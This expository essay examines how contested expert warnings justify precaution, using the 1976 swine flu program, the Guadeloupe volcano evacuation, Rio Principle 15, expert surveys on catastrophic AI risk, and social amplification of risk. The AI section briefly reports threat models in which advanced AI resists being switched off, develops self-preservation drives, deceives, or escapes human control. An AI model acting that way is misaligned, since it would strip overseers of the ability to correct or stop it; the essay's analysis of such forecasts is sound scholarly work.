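# How Disputed Expert Warnings Gain or Lose Legitimacy as Grounds for Precaution

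## What it means for a disputed warning to justify precaution

Experts sometimes warn of a grave danger that other experts, with similar training and the same data, deny. Such disagreement is ordinary in science and usually does little harm, because the field can wait for better evidence. It becomes a public problem when someone has to decide before that evidence arrives. Closing a town, banning a chemical or restricting a technology is sure to burden people, and the harm it is meant to prevent may never come. But if officials wait for proof, they may not get it until the harm has happened.

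A *contested expert risk judgment* is an estimate or warning of harm that some qualified people make and others reject. A *precautionary action* is a measure taken against a possible harm before there is conclusive evidence that the harm will occur. Most of the people involved are *outsiders*, who are affected by or responsible for a decision but cannot assess the technical evidence directly. The official who orders the action is usually an outsider too, and so depends on *legibility*, the degree to which outsiders can follow and check the steps from evidence to decision.

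The American swine flu program of 1976 had all of these elements. That February, a new influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 probably had no immunity to it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study requested by the US health secretary, reconstructs what the government did next. Its chapter *Sencer Decides* covers the March 10 meeting of the committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines. Everyone there thought a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not debate their estimates or have to defend them. Manufacturers needed a decision within about two weeks to buy enough eggs to make vaccine for the next flu season. Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington, asked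 at what point the government should stop preparing to inoculate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and set the goal of immunizing 213 million people in three months. President Gerald Ford adopted the plan. By turning private odds of 2 to 20 percent into a "strong possibility," Sencer acted as what risk researchers call an *amplification station*, a person, group or institution that receives information about a risk, alters it and passes it on. Such stations contribute to the *social amplification and attenuation of risk*, the process by which public response to a risk strengthens or weakens as information about it passes through people and institutions.

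The committee's reasoning also depended on *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, which makes the right standard of proof depend on how serious each error would be. Reuel Stallones, a committee member, later explained the logic to Neustadt and Fineberg as a four-cell table, which they describe in the chapter *Reflections*. The cells combined a program or no program with a pandemic or no pandemic, and only a pandemic without a program counted as a loss. On that basis, any probability of a pandemic above zero justifies immunizing everyone. The table left out the harm a needless program could do. The disease never reappeared, and the program caused unforeseen side effects and legal complications and damaged the health authorities' credibility.

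### Accepted and justified legitimacy

Whether the program was legitimate depends on what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if its power or authority meets some standard of justification. The same distinction applies to single decisions. A decision has *accepted legitimacy* if the people affected by it, including those who dislike it, regard it as rightly made. It has *justified legitimacy* if it deserves acceptance, whether or not people accept it.

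The political theorist David Beetham resists a clean division between legitimacy and justification. He holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people subject to it. He seems right at least that an official cannot justify an order to outsiders purely with evidence they cannot judge. Still, a decision can be legitimate or justified without being both.

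The swine flu program was fairly well accepted at the start, but its justification was weak. Congress voted $135 million for it, a Gallup poll in August found that 53 percent of Americans intended to get the shot, and more than 40 million eventually did. But TIME's *Medicine* column had reported in the spring that some legislators and doctors suspected election-year motives.

The absence of a pandemic does not show that the decision was bad, since an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen. Neustadt and Fineberg object that Sencer's memorandum tied both ordering the vaccine and injecting it to the manufacturers' two-week deadline, although only the ordering was urgent. In *Reflections* they argue that the government should have published its assumptions and delayed mass immunization until a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. The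 CDC's staff objected to waiting because immunity takes two weeks to develop, and flu could spread through a city in that time. Neustadt and Fineberg report that skeptics in the state health services thought they could have vaccinated people within two months of the virus reappearing. That is slow compared with a two-week spread, so the staff's objection still has some force. But it was a reason to debate the question at the March 10 meeting, and Sencer, who chaired it, chose not to.

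The reverse case comes from the same summer. On August 15, 1976, the prefect of Guadeloupe, the French state's representative on the Caribbean island, ordered 73,600 people to leave the area around the volcano La Soufrière. Earthquakes had been increasing for a year, and explosions had begun in July. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a timeline of the quarrel among the scientists. Haroun Tazieff, who headed the volcano observatories of the responsible Paris institute, repeatedly played down the risk. Robert Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee, thought an eruption could be imminent. On August 10 a third expert, John Tomblin, put the chance that magma was present at 25% and the chance of a large eruption, if it was, at 50%, or one in eight overall. On August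 16 the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

No large eruption came and nobody died. The evacuation lasted up to six months and cost an estimated $342 million, excluding uninsured losses. A report of fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant new magma near the surface, had weighed heavily in favor of evacuating. The glass later turned out to come from deposits from a 1530 eruption.

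Even so, the order looks defensible given what people could know at the time. Hincks and colleagues built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of conditional probabilities linking observations such as earthquakes and gases to hidden states such as rising magma. Seven volcanologists supplied the probabilities. Given the observations available on August 31, the network gave a mean probability of 0.5 for no eruption and about 0.4 for a magmatic one. The seven worked three decades later and acknowledged that they could not fully recover the thinking of 1976, so 0.4 is not what a panel would have said then. But Tomblin made his estimate of one in eight at the time, and that risk is hard to call negligible with more than 70,000 people in the danger zone.

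According to Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, some islanders still regard the evacuation as unnecessary, and many believe that the authorities exaggerated the risk for political reasons. The evacuation advanced an existing government policy of moving the banana port away from Basse-Terre, the administrative capital. The experts had also fought in public, each with a rival "truth", which left a lasting distrust of science, and the prefect's figure of 1 in 10,000 probably added to islanders' doubts.

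### Principle 15 and its gaps

The standard text on precaution in international law is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

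The wording is weaker than it may sound. It removes only one argument for delay, so a government may still decline to act because a measure is too expensive or would not work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares it with a statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under the Wingspread wording, precautionary measures *should be taken* even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread wording also drops the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible.

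Principle 15 sets no minimum standard of evidence. It treats a threat that rests on one odd laboratory result the same as one that nearly every specialist considers probable, because both lack full certainty. It calls for "cost-effective" measures, but judging whether a measure is worth its cost requires some idea of how likely the harm is. Experts usually disagree about that likelihood, so applying the principle brings back the dispute it was supposed to get around. Philosophers have proposed formal decision rules to fill the gap, but they disagree about those too.

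The Declaration makes states responsible for applying the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Principle 10 adds that citizens should have access to information and an opportunity to participate, and Principle 12 that measures against cross-border problems should be based on international consensus as far as possible. These principles give a minister no guidance on which experts to believe or what to do when the participants disagree.

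The swine flu case is a fair test of Principle 15, if one stretches that environmental text to cover a disease. Sencer's plan to inoculate the whole country and Alexander's stockpile would both have been compatible with it.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy of advice

An official can only act on a warning that gets through. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied why decision makers use some scientific information and ignore the rest, with cases from water management, farming research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. They concluded that information needs three attributes at once:

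- *Salience*, or relevance: it bears on a choice that somebody actually faces, and it arrives in time.
- *Credibility*: its audience perceives it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- *Legitimacy*: its audience perceives the process behind it as unbiased and fair, with due regard for the values and concerns of different parties.

The group's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), makes the same case to a wider scientific readership. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on crisis communication, the article is based on more than 30 case studies. All three attributes are perceptions, so the US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe may judge the same report differently. Legitimacy in this sense therefore resembles accepted legitimacy, but it applies to the advice rather than the decision.

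Advice can fail because it lacks one attribute, even if it is strong in the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked relevance. It addressed questions that the parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, took great care to be credible in its early years, using peer review and vetting participants. But participants from developing countries began to question its legitimacy because so few of its scientists and perspectives came from their part of the world. In Guadeloupe the warnings were clearly relevant, but they lost credibility once the public had watched the volcanologists contradict one another.

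Disputed warnings are always vulnerable to doubts about their credibility. Cash and colleagues observe that most people cannot check the science, so they judge credibility by proxy: who took part, what record the organization has, and whether interests seem to have steered the result. Opponents of a warning have every reason to point to the disagreement. Fixing one weakness can also create another. Scientists who keep their distance from officials gain credibility but may end up answering questions nobody asked, while those who work closely with officials risk looking like politicians. Sencer's committee worked closely with officials. Its advice was perfectly timed, but nobody outside the influenza field tested its logic, which is why Neustadt and Fineberg wanted separate scientific advisers to do so.

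The three criteria explain whether people will use a piece of advice, not whether it is correct. The report of fresh glass was wrong, even though in August 1976 it was relevant and credible enough to help empty a town.

### Catastrophic AI risk and three separate disputes

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the possibility that AI systems cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A typical warning has several steps: developers build systems more capable than people, fail to align them with human goals, and then cannot stop them. Experts dispute every step. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, gathered in September 2024, and found many bold claims with little support. They hold that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. Law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*,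 is more hopeful about estimating the risk. Tokson would estimate the probability of each step from precedents, such as AI systems that have pursued the wrong goal or species that a more capable species wiped out, and then multiply the probabilities. This method is sound if each probability is conditional on the steps before it, but the probabilities are hard to estimate. In 1976, influenza specialists had good records of three pandemics and still drew contradictory conclusions from them. Human extinction has no past cases, which does not show that the risk is small, because nobody would be left to record one. Tokson's precedents help only if they resemble the case at hand, which is a matter of judgment. Surveys of AI researchers collect such judgments but do not provide observed frequencies.

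People who argue about precaution often fail to separate whether the danger is real, whether a particular measure would reduce it, and who may impose that measure. Evidence on one of these questions may have little bearing on another. Alexander agreed with the rest of the committee that a pandemic was possible. He doubted the measure, particularly putting foreign material into 200 million people before anyone knew that they needed it. Stallones summarized the consensus as "If we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice," which treats the danger as sufficient reason for the measure. In Guadeloupe, the measure was evacuation, which was hardly in question, since people who have left a volcano are safe from it. The experts there fought over the danger, and much of the later bitterness concerned who had decided and for whose benefit. Guadeloupe was an overseas territory, and the president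 of France had visited in May and asked for a policy of zero risk.

The argument over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor rejected in 2024, mixed these issues together. The bill would have required safety testing of advanced AI models and made their developers liable for harm. Tokson supported it as a small step against catastrophe. Critics cited by Bareis and colleagues replied that such bills pull policy toward speculative threats and away from the harms AI already does. That is mostly an objection to the measure, and someone who thinks the danger is real could share it. It depends on whether attention to future harms crowds out attention to present ones, which one could investigate.

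Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, raised the question of authority by arguing that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the strength of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson answers that this principle would strike down much of existing law. That seems correct as a reply to the principle in its general form, since few regulations rest on beliefs that no reasonable person rejects. Tokson then appeals to the number of AI experts who are worried. Their number is evidence about the danger, but it does not give them authority over the people a restriction would burden, or settle whether a state legislature, a national government or an international body should impose one.

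## What AI experts disagree about and how it is measured

Outsiders learn how many AI experts are worried mostly from surveys. Survey organizers typically ask each expert for a probability, then combine the answers into one number. That number depends on whom they ask, what harm they describe, what deadline they set and how they combine the answers.

### From many answers to one number

AI Impacts, a group that has polled the field since 2016, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one version of its question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered that version. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question set no deadline, so respondents may have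 had different periods in mind, such as the next twenty years or the next thousand.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Two imaginary panels of five experts show how far apart they can be:

| | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1%, 1%, 2%, 40%, 56% | 2% | 20% |
| Panel B | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 10% |

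Panel B would appear five times as worried as panel A in a newspaper that reports medians, but half as worried in one that reports means. Panel A's answers alone could support the headline "Typical expert sees a 2% risk" or "Experts put the risk at one in five". If the panel's most alarmed member raised their estimate from 56% to 96%, the mean would rise to 28% and the median would stay at 2%.

The median describes a typical respondent. The mean gives every expert's answer equal weight, which is arguably better for someone worried about rare disasters, although a few careless answers of 90% can inflate it. In the AI Impacts survey the mean was more than three times the median, so the answers looked more like panel A's than panel B's, which neither figure shows alone.

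The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in wording and more than two years of AI progress. Expert surveys have a milder form of the same problem, because researchers decide whether to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the AI Impacts questions and reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had declined to take part. If skeptics decline more often than worried researchers, the survey overstates the field's concern.

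Asking more respondents doesn't help if they all draw on the same material. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' answer of about 10% falls between the surveyed researchers' median and mean. But the models learned from human writing, some of it about this question, so their answers add little independent evidence.

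AI researchers can seem more or less worried about extinction depending on what they are asked. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits. Karanam calls the result a "clear corrective to the media hype", but the team asked for each person's greatest worry, not for a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, so the London survey and the AI Impacts survey can both be accurate. The London survey also predates reasoning models, which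 work through a problem in steps before they reply.

Differences in deadlines and conditions cause similar confusion. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects AI researchers' personal estimates from September 2026, which range from over 10% within a decade to 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. These estimates cannot be compared directly as answers to one question.

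### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, known informally as "P(doom)". Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

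The answers formed two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control. On the claim about switching systems off, AI safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9.

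In Field's survey, the headline figure is that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weaker evidence of alarm than it sounds, because 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is small but still worth some researchers' time.

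Field also reports that only 21% of respondents had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This figure doesn't fit the paper's own table, in which 37% knew at least a little about the idea and the other 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Perhaps 21% is the share who ticked "heard of it". On either figure, most respondents knew little or nothing about a basic idea in the field whose warnings they were judging.

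The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Field concludes from this that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts. That would work if learning the concepts makes people worry, but worried people may just read more about safety, or skeptics may see no point in learning the vocabulary of a field they consider misguided. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from a fellowship program with which Field was affiliated, so their averages are weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

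### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

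Each expert rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24 AI risks. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, in the period to 2030. This let them show how unsure they were, which a single number would not. They rated each risk twice, once assuming no new measures against it and once assuming that governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

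Without new measures, the panel's mean estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, that estimate fell to 12%. Four other risks stayed above 10%: weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. The estimate for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, fell by eight points to 9%, and no estimate fell below 5%.

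The study counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a civilizational scale to things like democracy or privacy. A wave of online fraud could qualify without killing anybody, so none of the 24 figures is an estimate of mass death, extinction or permanent loss of human control. Adding the figures together also wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could count under several headings.

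Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Like the early climate panel, theirs leaned heavily toward rich regions, with 79% of its members from Europe or North America. The survey described the mitigation scenario in a single sentence, so each expert had to imagine a package of measures. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore shows that the panel thinks some mitigation would help, but it doesn't show which measures would.

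The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defines catastrophe much more strictly, as an event that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers from May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 10%.

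The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. LEAP calls this a "major harm event", while the Delphi study would class a loss only slightly above $100 billion as a catastrophe. A minister who heard only that "experts expect an AI catastrophe" could not tell which kind of event they meant.

LEAP's two scenarios also reveal a disagreement about timing that a single number would hide. Two experts may agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be and still give forecasts for the century that differ fivefold, because one expects such AI by 2030 and the other doesn't. The disagreement about timing, at least, will be resolved soon. An earlier analysis of the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation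 in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

Even the people who run forecasting panels can misinterpret the answers. One early LEAP question asked panelists to predict how forecasters would later judge the speed of AI progress. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute misreported what the answers meant and revised its report after an objection.

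Some of the newest surveys do not ask respondents for a probability. One covered 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a project supported by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for U.S. leadership in AI. A respondent's threshold might have been 0.1% or 30%. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Respondents could favor that policy whether they put the probability of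 catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

### What debate between the two sides achieved

If experts differed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments, discussion should narrow their disagreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risks, and offered them money for persuading one another. The organizers' announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, says the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

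The gap between experts and superforecasters was wider on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed strongly among themselves, with a quarter at 0.25% or below and a quarter at 12% or above. According to the tournament's report, few participants changed their minds.

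Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, then tried *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, here through months of structured discussion in small groups. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, report that the sides hardly converged, but that their dispute turned out to be primarily about causal models, forecasts and conceptions of intelligence and control rather than morals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a follow-up to the tournament that traced many of the disagreements to worldviews that go well beyond AI, which would explain why a few months of talk about AI changed so little. The two sides may both have been reasonable, since people who reason well from different starting points can continue to disagree until new evidence arrives.

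Koçak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without bringing participants together. They used language models to analyze 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers have appeared. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and labeled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal belief or a value. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made more than 9,000 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, and the models looked for the premises on which the arguments diverged.

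Causal beliefs made up 40% of these root disagreements, forecasts 26%, facts about the present 19%, and values only 11%. Facts about the present were a larger share, 39%, of the premises that speakers used. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a disastrous failure. Researchers can gather evidence on the first question as the technology develops. The second is harder to test, because a direct test would require such a failure.

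The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, and a host who likes technical conversation probably draws out technical disagreements. Speakers also leave many values unstated, so the models had to infer them. But the adversarial collaboration reached much the same result after months in which participants could have voiced such values, which makes the result more believable.

However, the finding concerns only the danger. Even if two people agreed on the forecasts and both found extinction unacceptable, they might disagree about how much present benefit to give up to reduce its probability from 2% to 1%, which is largely a question of values.

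### Whether policy can rest on these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on such probabilities at all. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so a forecaster whose estimate supports the restriction must be able to explain that estimate to a skeptic. They consider the ways a forecaster could do this and find that none works for extinction from AI.

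Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from a *reference class*, a set of similar past events, such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Extinction from AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as substitutes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid should hit Earth without a record of past catastrophes, because they can calculate it from thousands of small impacts and accepted physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and human institutions, so estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

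People sometimes trust an unexplained judgment from a forecaster with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, but never reports less than 1%, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes 1%. Suppose the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. G is then wrong on only about one event in a hundred, and each error barely lowers G's score. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that F is better.

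That number is too pessimistic because it was calculated as if F and G forecast different events, in which case luck in the outcomes hides the small difference in skill. In a tournament, both would answer the same questions, and much of the luck would cancel. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. It would then take about 11/ε² questions, or roughly 100,000, to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. But nobody has resolved 1,000 independent questions about rare events that resemble losing control of AI, so the conclusion still holds.

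In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of the tournament's short-run forecasts, including those on AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that anyone who uses the extinction estimates should prefer those of the forecasting experts. But the evidence is limited because it covers only advances that happened, and someone who gave high odds to everything would do well on that test. Skill at predicting AI's abilities also may not extend to predicting what those abilities will do to humanity.

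Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it penalizes a forecaster infinitely for giving 0% to something that happens but only slightly for giving 1% to something that never does. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

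The usual reply is that a policy decision implies an estimate of the risk even if nobody states one. Suppose a restriction would cost $20 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. On expected cost alone, the restriction is worthwhile if the chance without it is above 0.4%. A government that makes this comparison and declines the restriction is acting as if the chance were lower. A reader of the essay raised a related objection, asking how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk.

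They can partly answer this by saying that an implied number constrains only officials who decide by expected cost, and has no more evidence behind it than a stated one. They object that the state cannot use a guess to justify a restriction to the people it burdens, and pointing out that inaction also involves a guess doesn't make the first guess any better. But their position then depends on a political principle about who bears the burden of proof, which does not follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Someone who thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe could accept the whole argument about reference classes and still reach the opposite conclusion. The claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk also compares probabilities, so it needs the kind of support they demand from others. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is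 negligible, but the reader sensibly asked for policies that help if the risk is high as well.

Another reader noted a problem for both sides: companies try to make their AI systems controllable simply to sell them, so there is no clear "risk without safety work" to estimate. An expert may also estimate the risk at 2% because she expects governments to act in time. An official who took that estimate as a reason to do nothing would undermine the assumption behind it. Estimates under stated scenarios, such as those in the Delphi study and LEAP, reduce this problem but do not remove it, because experts still imagine different responses within each scenario.

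Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for setting out its participants' reasoning, and object most to surveys that give aggregate numbers without the reasoning behind them. They do not want forecasters to stop publishing, but they do urge people to "cut the charade of quantification" and express their fears in words. However, a warning in words can obscure as much as one in numbers. Sencer's phrase "strong possibility" hid the low odds that the committee privately gave to swine flu.

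## How a warning grows or fades as it passes through society

Sencer changed the swine flu warning in a single memorandum. Most warnings go through many more people before anyone acts on them, and any of those people may make the danger sound larger or smaller. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tried to describe this whole process and explain why some hazards that technical experts consider minor cause great public concern and economic damage, while others that experts consider serious attract little interest.

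### From the first signal to the public response

The 1988 framework borrows from communications theory, where "amplification" means either strengthening or weakening a signal. The process starts with a *risk event*, anything that makes a hazard noticeable, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of polluted soil. News of the event passes through amplification stations. Kasperson and colleagues list scientists who assess the risk, institutions that manage it, public agencies, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. Anyone who hears the news is also a station. A station can alter the message twice, first by interpreting it and then by rewording it for the next audience.

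The people who assess a risk can be the first to alter the warning about it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, so the agency focused on contamination there, although it knew that leaded gasoline also released the chemical into the air. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard about tainted food and water but not tainted air.

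A message can have four kinds of meaning, and a station can change any of them. For a factory that pollutes the air, the *factual* meaning might be that it emits a certain amount per day, as measured by a government agency. The *inferential* meaning is a conclusion from those facts, such as that the emission threatens people's health. The *value-related* meaning is a judgment by some standard, such as that the emission exceeds the legal limit. The *symbolic* meaning is an image the message evokes, such as "big business". Sencer's "strong possibility" changed the inference but not the facts about Fort Dix. Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing symbols may be the most powerful change. They also think that people tolerate weaker evidence when a message appeals to something they value, and that a prestigious source can make up for thin content, at least for a while.

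They divide the response to a message into seven steps. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, can illustrate them. During the accident, news spread that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days, blow the head off the reactor and release radioactive material. Government engineers disagreed about this, and the fear proved mistaken, because the reactor held too little oxygen for the hydrogen to explode. An imaginary woman living nearby might have responded like this:

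1. *Filtering.* She notices the report about the bubble and misses a long briefing on radiation readings.
2. *Decoding.* She takes "hydrogen bubble" to mean something like a hydrogen bomb.
3. *Processing.* She judges how likely an explosion is by how easily she can picture one.
4. *Attaching values.* She decides that no company has the right to expose her children to this.
5. *Interacting with peers.* She sees her neighbors packing and concludes that her fear is reasonable.
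6. *Forming an intention.* She resolves to leave, and to oppose the plant afterwards.
7. *Acting.* She drives away and later joins a protest.

She might have gone the other way at any of these steps. If her neighbors had been mowing their lawns, she might have stayed.

### Three Mile Island and radon

The radiation from Three Mile Island probably killed nobody. But the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, and it led to stricter regulation, stronger opposition to nuclear power and less use of reactors around the world. Kasperson and colleagues call such effects *secondary impacts* and compare them to ripples in a pond. People also react to these impacts, which can spread the damage to other places and industries. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese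 from all producers then fell by more than 25%.

Part of the explanation is *signal value*, what people take an event to mean for the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small reactor accident can alarm them much more if they conclude that nobody controls the technology and that worse accidents will follow. A public dispute among scientists may have a similar effect, since people may infer that the experts do not understand the hazard. Kasperson and colleagues expect such disputes to increase concern about risks people already fear. They make no prediction about risks people do not yet fear, where a dispute might just as easily give people a reason to wait.

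The public response can also change the physical risk. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. According to Kasperson and colleagues, shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor. The checks presumably found some faults too, but the paper gives no figures to show whether this reduced the risk more than the extra shutdowns and restarts increased it.

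Kasperson and colleagues use indoor radon as a contrasting case. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil, collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. They class it with smoking and driving without a seat belt as a serious, well-documented hazard that the public takes little interest in.

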